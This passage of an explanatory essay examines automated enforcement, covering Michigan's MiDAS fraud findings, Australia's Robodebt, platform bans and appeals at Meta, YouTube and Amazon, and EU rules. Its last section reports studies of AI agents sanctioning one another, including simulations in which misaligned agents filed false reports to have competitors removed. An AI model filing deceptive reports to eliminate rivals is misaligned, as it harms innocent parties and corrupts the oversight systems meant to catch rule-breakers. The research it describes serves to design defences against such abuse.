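| Decided by software alone, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed cases decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Unappealed cases flagged by software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

If the cases reviewed in 2016 are part of the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the rest to reach 85% overall. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, but that rate is too high according to the agency's own results.

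The figure of 40,000 people is also uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) uses it for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings the agency later confirmed. The final count was 49,910 people with at least one case, including those who had appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of roughly 67,700 cases. If the reversals were spread evenly, about 32,000 people had a finding reversed, not counting anyone who won on appeal.

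The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but they should never have faced the penalty, which was often several times larger.

The reversal rates also depend on who had the burden of proof. MiDAS had treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud. Many of its findings rested on an employer's total wages for a quarter, which it had spread evenly over the weeks. In the review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't respond. Some of the reversed findings may therefore have been correct, but the agency had no adequate evidence for them.

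### Thirty days to object

Only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 cases, about 7%, were resolved through appeals. The agency later reversed 70% of the rest, but an official who had assumed those cases were correct would have thought the system very accurate. This is the correction loop, in which errors that nobody appeals are counted as successes.

Many people missed the deadline because they didn't know they had been accused. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims and often posted its questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Kohl reports that the agency treated an unappealed finding as final after 30 days even if the claimant had never received it. In 2024, the agency was still taking some people's wages and tax refunds because of such findings.

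Some of the people who sued did have a chance to object. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices before it took any money, and that state law gave them several levels of appeal. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading letters in her online account. The court therefore dismissed the claims against two supervisors, without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

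But appealing on time did not always prevent the loss. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested within the deadline. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was unresolved. The agency declared its findings "null and void" in September, and it later returned his money.

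The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that people in Bauserman's position could seek damages from the state. A $20 million settlement followed in October 2022, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. It covered only people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, because others had missed the deadline to sue. According to Bridge Michigan, a judge gave final approval in January 2024, when the group numbered about 3,200. Their lawyer said each of them would receive more than they had lost. The group was a small fraction of the people whose findings the agency had reversed, though the agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds in 2017.

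### How Robodebt created debts from an average

In Australia, the benefits agency Centrelink ran a similar scheme, known as Robodebt, from 2015. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* explains the claims against it. Centrelink compared people's tax records with the income it had used to calculate their benefits, told them about any difference, and asked them to check, confirm or update their income. Where it lacked evidence of when someone had earned the money, it averaged the income in their tax record across fortnights and used the result to claim that it had overpaid them.

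Suppose a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $100. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. He then loses his job, truthfully reports no income and receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. His tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight without work | What happened | After averaging |
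|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment is $5,850, although the man received exactly what he was entitled to. The calculation would be correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it. The annual total is the same for both people, so no one can tell from it which of them owes money.

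Michigan used the same method over three-month periods. If the state had found the same overpayment and called it fraud, a fourfold penalty would have raised the bill to $29,250. Claimants who reported honestly could still face this, and their reports could even create the discrepancy that MiDAS searched for.

A creditor normally has to prove a debt, but Robodebt reversed this burden. The man in the example would have had to find payslips or bank records, possibly several years old, to show when he had earned the money. If he couldn't, Centrelink would use the average. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, lists this shift in the burden of proof among the common defects of automated systems for detecting benefit fraud. Centrelink recovered many of the debts through debt collectors or by taking tax refunds. Collecting a false debt took money that people were entitled to keep, even if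 Centrelink never accused them of fraud.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which measured income by the fortnight.

The inquiry also affected compensation. The first class action was settled in 2021, and people received about A$112 million. In 2024, group members challenged that settlement, arguing that they had agreed to it without important evidence that later came out at the Royal Commission. In 2025, the government agreed, without admitting liability, to a new settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier payments and refunds. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court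 approved it on June 23, 2026. The lawyers running the scheme expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

### Did the schemes reinforce themselves?

In Michigan, the agency had an obvious possible motive for accusing people of fraud, because the penalties brought in a great deal of money, though sources measure the amount differently. Kohl reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. Gilman gives the same figures for the penalties collected per year, not the size of the fund. The plaintiffs in the Cahoo case alleged that a contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016.

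These figures don't show that the agency spent the penalties on finding more fraud, as the money loop requires, and it seems to have needed little extra money for that. Gilman reports that the agency cut a third of its jobs when MiDAS arrived, including almost all its fraud investigators' jobs, and that suspected fraud rose fivefold in one year. In the capacity model, an operator has to reinvest part of what it collects to handle more cases. Michigan handled many more cases with fewer people because software had greatly reduced the cost of each one.

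The evidence for the correction loop is much stronger. Accusations made it harder for people to fight back, since those who had lost a job and then part of their income could seldom pay a lawyer. The plaintiffs alleged that after a fraud finding they also lost the free advocate the state otherwise provided, and that officials removed some administrative law judges from fraud cases after the judges raised concerns. Bankruptcy did not reliably clear the debt either. When a bankrupt claimant owed a debt for fraud, agency staff generally prepared a file so that the attorney general could oppose canceling the debt, and they had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

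In Australia, tribunal members ruled against averaged debts in individual cases from 2017, but the government neither appealed those rulings nor stopped averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and Centrelink kept sending the same demands to others.

There is little sign of the other two loops. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not learn from its earlier findings, so a data loop could have arisen only through the people who wrote the rules. The exit loop requires a rival whose service gets worse, and a state's tax office has no rival. However, seizures and fraud records damaged people's finances and job prospects, which left them more dependent on benefits.

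### What stopped them

The director of Michigan's agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to the 2021 ruling, she did so because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Gilman instead emphasizes outside pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. Both explanations are plausible, since the lawsuit and press coverage had already begun when staff warned her.

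Some evidence came from cases already waiting for a judge. The agency took back about 8,500 of them so its own staff could review them first. By September 2015, staff had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, about 8% (FOX 17, 2015).

The debts the software had created remained after it was turned off. In September 2015, the US Labor Department told the director that an automated system may not determine fraud, and she replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 of the software's decisions in 2016. A court settlement in early 2017 required it to review the findings from the automated period and suspend collection on them. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

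*Equitable Access in the Unemployment Insurance (UI) Program* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023) restated the federal position that computers may take in claims, but "merit staff", meaning civil servants hired under a merit system, must judge the claims and decide whether there was an overpayment. It also warned states about forms with fixed answers and advised them to let people explain in their own words. For example, someone who has found a new job might truthfully answer "yes" to "Are you working full time?" when the agency wants to know about a period two years earlier. Other jurisdictions have their own legal requirements for human review.

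Robodebt took longer to stop. In November 2019, the Australian government gave up using averages as the only basis for a debt. Days later, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised this way against Deanna Amato was unlawful. Unlike the earlier tribunal rulings, which had settled individual debts, a Federal Court ruling put at risk all the debts based on the same calculation.

Both schemes ended suddenly after years in which complaints had little effect. This differs from the capacity model, in which losses are steady. Neither agency's power had become entrenched, because courts and officials could still stop it. Individual claimants were in a much weaker position, and some suffered irreversible harm. The Australian settlement includes a category for close relatives of people who died partly because of a false debt.

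### Bad law, ignored warnings or joined functions

In both governments, the main cause may have been bad rules and officials who ignored warnings, rather than combined control. If so, separating the functions would have changed little.

Michigan provides good evidence for this view. Agency staff could also decide cases, using the same logic trees (fixed sequences of questions and outcomes) as the software. The trees required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer the questionnaire, whether staff or software handled the case. The agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review the software's proposed decisions, but the agency did not do this. Stephen Geskey, who directed its policy unit, testified that he had objected to the logic trees for fraud and been ignored. After automation ended, a critic told Metro Times that staff were still applying many of the same abusive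 standards.

By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that involved staff and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. It attributed 72% of those reversals to averaged wages. Without those errors, it would have reversed about 13% of the cases. This is only a rough test, but it suggests that one bad rule caused most of the reversals despite staff involvement.

The agency eventually reversed 85% of the cases that software had decided alone and only 44% of those sent to an investigator. This suggests that even a weak human check prevented many errors. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence, which would have been upheld anyway.

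Bad rules explain the agencies' false accusations, but not why so many of them became debts. If the agency had needed an outside judge's approval before taking any money, it would have had to show evidence of intent in each case. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* quotes Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, saying that judges dismissed almost every case he had seen go to a hearing. Those were only the cases that people appealed, so the agency's claims in them may have been unusually weak. Still, the agency would probably have dropped its averaging rule much sooner if it had kept losing before it could collect.

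A separate judge might not have protected someone whose notice went to an old address, because courts also rule against people who fail to respond. To prevent this, the judge would have needed to check that the person had received the notice and that the evidence supported the claim. Combined control also partly explains why agencies ignore warnings. An agency can disregard its own lawyers for years if it needs nobody's agreement to collect. If it had to win its cases first, it would find out sooner whether the lawyers were right.

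### What carries over to learning systems

The district court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." Robodebt's central calculation was a division. Both schemes penalized people on a large scale with a fixed rule, accusations that took little effort to make, a short deadline and direct access to people's money, without needing a system that learns or pursues a goal.

Simple rules also made both schemes easier to challenge. Once a lawyer understood how averaging worked, she could explain with a few numbers why it produced false debts, and the same explanation applied to every case that used it. If a model had combined hundreds of factors to estimate the risk of fraud, she might have had to show separately for each client why the estimate was wrong.

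The Dutch child care benefits scandal came closer to this. Gilman describes an algorithm that associated low-income and minority parents with a higher risk of fraud. As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations and had to prove their innocence, but could not find out why they were accused or what evidence was missing. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

A learning system could also find weaknesses that MiDAS exploited only by accident. MiDAS looked for discrepancies, and many of the people it accused did not respond because they had moved or stopped checking their accounts. Even if nobody told it to target people who can't defend themselves, a system rewarded for money collected would tend to accuse them more often, since its records would show that they rarely appeal. Rewarding it for the number of findings that survive an independent review would give it much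 less incentive to target them, provided that the reviewers also looked at cases nobody had appealed.

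## Appeals decided by the system that imposed the penalty

People accused of fraud in Michigan could appeal, but the agency treated a finding as final after 30 days even if the notice had never arrived. Users can also appeal when a large platform removes a video, blocks a seller or closes an account, but often the platform itself or the party that asked for the penalty decides the appeal.

An independent appeal needs a reviewer who did not impose the sanction, does not gain from it and can reverse it. A formal right of appeal can fail any of these conditions. The kettle program decided the seller's appeal against its own penalty by comparing the same two prices again. An outside firm would be a new reviewer, but if the marketplace paid it for each removal, it would have a reason to rule against her. An employee might agree with her but have no authority to restore the listing.

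She also needs to know that the price was the problem. If the marketplace tells her only that she broke its rules, she won't know what to contest.

### How Meta closes an account

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes how Meta disables accounts. For most violations, Meta removes the post and may give the account a strike that expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning. Later ones bring restrictions, such as losing live video, and Meta disables the account when the strikes reach a threshold. But it can also disable an account after a single violation it considers severe enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, so a user wrongly accused of that can lose the account without an earlier warning.

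Meta writes the rules for its platforms, finds the violations, closes the accounts and hears the appeals. Only Meta can refer an account closure to the Oversight Board for review. It first did so with an Instagram account that had more than 70,000 followers and had posted images of a bullseye over a journalist's face. In June 2026, the Board agreed with the ban but criticized Meta's process. It said users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and that human review should have priority in borderline cases.

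It is unclear how often a person decides an appeal. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years, and that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals of account disablement. This could mean that people read every appeal, or that they only check the system that reads them. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta planned to use AI for the appeals as well, which goes further than Meta's announcement.

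### Documented errors and unexplained bans

The best evidence of wrongful closures comes from cases in which Meta reversed its own decision. ABC News in Australia reported in July 2025 on Madison Archer, a beautician whose business account Meta had permanently disabled after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts that she appealed within minutes and Meta rejected the appeal. After ABC News contacted the company, it restored the account and apologized.

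Human review doesn't always catch a mistaken penalty. In August 2025, the BBC reported, in an article quoted by Slashdot, that it understood a moderator had double-checked one man's Instagram ban in June and upheld it. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Meta banned him again.

In other cases, outsiders can't tell whether the ban was a mistake. The New York Times reported in July 2026 on Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but, according to Notebookcheck, never identified the post that broke them. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Meta also disabled the accounts of Jasmine Ault in Toronto, and SmarterArticles points out that nobody outside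 the company knows why. Ault told CBC News that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, but it gave her another chatbot.

The evidence that the problem is widespread is mostly anecdotal. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments on its case, largely from users who said Meta had banned them wrongly or without a clear reason, though some of them may have broken the rules. In June 2025, Meta admitted wrongly removing some Facebook Groups, but TechRound reports that it denied any wider problem with bans.

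Meta's statistics don't settle the question. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, a total that includes everything Meta left alone. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Both figures could be true. If people post 200 billion items in a quarter and Meta removes 3 million a day, a 20% error rate among removals means 54 million mistakes, or 0.027% of all content. Meta has reported fewer mistakes since Kaplan's statement, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled them in late 2025. Neither error rate shows how many accounts Meta closes wrongly.

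Meta also says that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. A spokesman said older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. If Meta is right, software may be better than people at making the first decision. But a less accurate second reviewer can still be useful if she makes different mistakes.

Suppose software closes 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 users appeal. If the same software reviewed the appeals using the same data, it would probably confirm nearly every closure. A human reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time would restore 45 of the 50 innocent users, but also 95 of the 950 who broke the rules. Meta could avoid many of those 95 errors by sending the 140 cases on which the human and the software disagree to a second reviewer.

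### Who decides a Content ID dispute

YouTube publishes much more about its copyright disputes. Approved rights holders supply its Content ID system with reference files, such as songs and films. YouTube makes a digital fingerprint of each file and automatically claims videos that match it. A rights holder can block the video or collect its advertising revenue. In 2025, rights holders chose the revenue for over 90% of claims.

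An uploader can dispute a Content ID claim, but the claimant, who usually earns money from the claim, decides the first two rounds. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* gives the claimant 30 days to respond to the dispute and, if the uploader appeals, another 7 days.

A claimant who rejects the appeal can file a formal removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike. The uploader can contest the removal, and if neither side withdraws, YouTube restores the video and the claimant has to go to court. An uploader may therefore have to risk a strike to get the dispute before an independent judge.

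TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports the latest figures.

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won after a rejected dispute | 75% |
| Claims that reached the point where the claimant had to sue | 10,698 |

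Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 claims led to a lawsuit. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports about 6.9 million manual claims that year, so about 99.7% of Content ID claims were automatic.

### Why few disputes don't prove few errors

Uploaders don't dispute more than 99% of claims, but that doesn't show that the claims are right. Michigan's agency later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. At the 2025 rates, a million claims produce about 5,100 disputes, and uploaders win about 3,440 of them. If we assume for simplicity that every dispute is decided correctly, those 3,440 claims were wrong.

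| Wrong claims per million | Share of wronged uploaders who dispute | Disputes won | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,440 | 100% | 3,440 | 0.34% |
| 34,400 | 10% | 3,440 | 3.4% |
| 172,000 | 2% | 3,440 | 17.2% |

YouTube would publish identical figures in all three cases.

An uploader with a good case may still decide not to pursue it. Suppose a claim costs her $30 in advertising revenue, and she would pay $500 to avoid a strike. If she is 90% sure of winning a case that she pursues to the final stage, her expected gain is $27 and her expected loss is $50, so she lets the claimant keep the money. A first dispute carries less risk, but it still takes time and could leave her waiting for a month.

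The share of disputes that uploaders win isn't an error rate either. TorrentFreak explains that uploaders typically win because the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond in time. A company facing thousands of disputes might give up some valid claims because answering those disputes isn't worth the effort.

In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones. If people are equally willing to dispute both kinds, the automated claims are probably more accurate, though these rates don't show how accurate they are.

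### Turning the enforcer against a rival

An automated enforcer can also punish people because of someone else's false report. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a complaint that a British seller posted on Amazon's forum in the summer of 2026. The seller believed a competitor was trying to get rid of him because his lower prices and faster shipping kept winning him the Buy Box.

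By his account, a few buyers placed orders, asked for refunds, left one-star ratings and then reported his goods as counterfeit. He sent Amazon his invoices, and Amazon restored the product a few days later. More orders followed. The buyers canceled them within hours but could still leave ratings. Three days after restoring the product, Amazon suspended his entire account over the same counterfeit allegation. He sent the invoices again. Amazon cleared the product but left the account suspended and told him to wait 72 hours.

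The Amazon representative who replied on the forum took his concerns seriously but had "almost zero ability to assist" with problems involving buyers, because of limited access to information. This representative could not check the accusation of sabotage or restore the account.

This all comes from one seller's unverified post, and he may be wrong about the competitor. The representative also pointed out that some brands require sellers to have written permission, so invoices aren't always enough. But the method the seller describes is plausible because it would be cheap. Suppose the fake orders and complaints cost a rival £300, and the rival earns an extra £100 for every day the seller is gone. If Amazon takes ten days to restore the account, the rival makes £700 even though the seller wins his appeal, but if it takes two days, the rival loses £100. Fast appeals therefore protect sellers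 from sabotage as well as from honest mistakes.

Since August 31, 2026, Amazon has limited the damage from some penalties in the United States. If a product that a seller ships himself performs badly on measures such as late delivery, Amazon warns the seller and switches off that offer rather than the whole account, according to *Amazon blocks the failing FBM offer, not the account, from August 31* (Rijo, 2026). The announcement doesn't cover counterfeit complaints, so it would not have helped the British seller with his suspension. Sellers objected that a single bad order could switch off a slow-selling product.

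People have used false copyright claims in a similar way. Music Business Worldwide (2026), drawing on a report by The Verge, describes a user who used a music distributor's access to Content ID to claim the folk singer Murphy Campbell's own YouTube videos. The distributor later said it had banned the user and that the claims had been released.

In another case, which 404 Media reported, a company told YouTube that it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) recounts that YouTube removed her video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from 404 Media.

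Journalists have had similar success with Amazon. *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon* (Foran, 2026) describes a customer in Ontario who got only chatbots and automated replies until CTV News contacted the company. Amazon then restored her account, apologized and gave her a $200 gift card. These cases show that a person with authority could correct the penalty quickly. They are weak evidence of how often such penalties are wrong, because reporters choose cases that make good stories.

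### What the EU requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, requires a platform that removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends her account, to give her specific reasons. These must include the facts behind the decision, the rule she broke and whether the platform used automated means. Meta told Ault only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", which would hardly meet that requirement.

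Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. However, these staff can work for the same department that closed the account.

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The body must be independent of the platform, and its reviewers' pay must not depend on the outcome. It may still have an incentive to favor users, because they choose the body and platforms pay most of the fees, so generous decisions could attract more cases. The main weakness of these bodies is that their decisions aren't binding. A platform has to take part in good faith, but if it rejects the result, the user has to go to court.

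Hanson could use this route from Portugal, although Meta had told her she couldn't request another review. Ault and the British seller couldn't use it because they live outside the EU.

The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse and how accurate their automated tools are. Like YouTube's dispute figures, the number of reversals covers only decisions that people complained about. An error rate based on a random sample of all decisions would be much more informative, but the Act itself does not require platforms to calculate it that way.

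### Whether volume leaves no alternative

Platforms reply that they face too much fraud and abuse for people to judge each case before acting. Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centers. Checking the scam ads alone, at three minutes each, would take about 4,400 full-time reviewers. Delay would be an even bigger problem, because scammers could keep cheating people while their ads waited for review.

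In the Oversight Board case, Meta didn't promptly review the posts that threatened the journalist, and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. A rule requiring Meta to wait for an independent judge before removing anything would have left her in danger for longer.

The volume of cases is a good argument for automating the initial action, but a much weaker one for automating appeals. YouTube would need about 70,000 people to review the 2.5 billion Content ID claims at three minutes each, but only about 1,200 to review the 12.8 million disputes at ten minutes each.

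Making appeals easier would also increase their number, however. If uploaders disputed a tenth of all claims, YouTube would need about 23,000 reviewers. The Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem. Platforms don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content, and after a warning they must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file obviously unfounded ones. Platforms could also charge a small deposit, refunded to anyone who wins, although this would discourage some people with little money.

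A platform can identify the post and the rule at issue without revealing which signals led its software to the account. Detailed reasons can help scammers avoid detection next time, but the post and the rule would have told a scammer little he didn't already know, and they would have shown Hanson what to contest.

Platforms can also make the automatic penalty easier to undo. The Oversight Board suggested that a long but temporary suspension might be fairer than a permanent ban in some serious cases. Software may have only seconds to stop a fraudulent account from posting, but erasing the account's contents is rarely as urgent. Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information. It could have kept the account locked and the data intact until someone with the power to restore the account had read her appeal.

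## AI agents that hold sanctions over others

The software that closes accounts at Meta applies rules that the company wrote, but an AI agent has more freedom to choose a penalty. An agent is a language model that has been given a goal in ordinary words and tools such as a command line or an email account. It repeatedly reads what has happened so far and chooses its next action. An agent that is told to keep suppliers on schedule and can release payments may withhold one after a late delivery, even though nobody programmed that penalty.

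Any tool that can cause a loss can become an enforcement lever, but some levers work only if somebody else acts.

| Lever | Example | Who else has to act before the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking access | An agent that manages a company's computers disables an employee's password | Nobody |
| Withholding payment | A purchasing agent refuses to pay for a delivery | Nobody, though the supplier can sue afterwards |
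| Closing an account | A marketplace agent shuts out a seller | Nobody |
| Lowering a reputation score | An agent rates a trading partner as unreliable | Those who read the score, unless their software automatically avoids low scores |
| Reporting to an authority | An agent accuses a user of fraud | The authority, unless it punishes on every report |

A bad score or a report from an AI agent can become a direct sanction when somebody else automates the response to it, even if the agent itself does not change.

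Agents can also be punished themselves. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list penalties such as lower scores, loss of tools, temporary exclusion and permanent bans. They warn that a developer can easily copy or relaunch a punished agent. The penalty then applies to an identity that nobody uses anymore, and a fresh copy is a very good alternative to accepting the penalty.

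### Whether agents punish when it costs them

Economists study voluntary punishment with the public goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a version with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. If all seven agents belonged to the same pool, an agent got back 0.23 tokens for each one it put in, so it earned the most by keeping everything while the others contributed.

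Each agent also chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one.

Punishment could be very effective. An agent that kept all 20 tokens gained about 15.4 by doing so, but lost 18 if each of the other six spent one token to punish it.

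| Players | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

All nine model configurations rewarded more than they punished, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. The Llama agents contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished. The possibility of punishment may have increased their cooperation, but actual punishment can't explain much of it.

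Several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated poorly. One of them, o1-mini, contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested these models in early 2025 and ran two of the nine configurations only once, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests whether the chance to punish makes agents contribute more. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, using six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. In comparable experiments with people, adding punishment raised the average contribution in the last round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. With the models, contributions fell at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

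One reason may be that some of the models punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gives agents no reason to contribute. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. Teo considers these patterns provisional because they changed with the wording of the instructions. The program that read the agents' answers also counted unreadable ones as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

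*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, seems to contradict this. It found that punishment supported cooperation among eight agents that split restaurant bills. But the instructions told some agents to punish anyone who ordered an expensive meal, and others to start cooperating once somebody had punished them. The agents could evidently follow those instructions, but that is weak evidence that they would choose to punish, or respond to punishment, without them.

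### False reports against competitors

Punishing someone in the public goods game costs tokens, but agents may behave differently when a penalty removes a competitor. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three such settings for 15 rounds each. Marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for votes from 64 simulated users. Pairs of chatbots answered the same requests, and simulated users chose the better answer. Fishing companies shared a lake where overfishing could wipe out the stock.

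Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent could report another for breaking them. In the simplest version, every report immediately removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Half of the agents were misaligned because Ye and Steinhardt had trained them on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They trained the other half on good advice and secure code.

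The misaligned agents broke the rules more often. In the marketing and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports was also false, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. Some misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor, although nobody had trained them to use reports this way.

In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by the agents' interests, since a marketing agent benefits when any competitor disappears, but a fishing company benefits most when the companies that overfish disappear. If they are right, an accurate report is poor evidence that an agent is honest, because the agent may have reported accurately only out of self-interest.

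In the fishing setting, agents that had no special training but had instructions to win at all costs reported so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Only the platform had formal power to remove agents in these simulations, but because it acted on every report, any agent could get another removed by reporting it. The British seller who suspected a competitor of filing false counterfeit complaints described the same weakness in Amazon's system.

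A language model decided which agents had broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss violations, so some of the reports it counted as false may have been true. These misses probably don't explain the whole result, because the same model also judged the reports that well-behaved agents filed.

### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make the system harder to abuse. In one version, a small language model checked every report before the platform removed any agent. This improved results in all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent, but an agent whose false report failed could try again in the next round without penalty. Another version removed any agent whose report failed the check. This stopped habitual liars, but it also removed honest agents that made one mistake.

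Two other versions gave every agent a reputation. If the platform has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the agent's reputation is:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports someone, the platform adds the agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and checks the target once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with a single report, while an agent with a poor record has to report repeatedly or needs others to report the same target.

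An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. The more robust version replaces *f* with *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so that each false report is penalized more heavily than the one before. The table shows what happens to an agent that lies in half of its reports when *k* is 3.

| Reports so far | False reports count once | False reports count three times | Cost grows with each false report |
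|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 true, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20 true, 20 false | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

If false reports counted once, this agent could still trigger a check after 40 reports by filing two against the same target. With growing penalties, it would need to file about 20.

To compare the versions, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each one removed rule-breakers while sparing everyone else. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. These are the scores for agents trained on bad advice and insecure code:

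| What the platform does | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks, and removes false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Uses reputation, false reports count once | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Uses reputation, with growing costs | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

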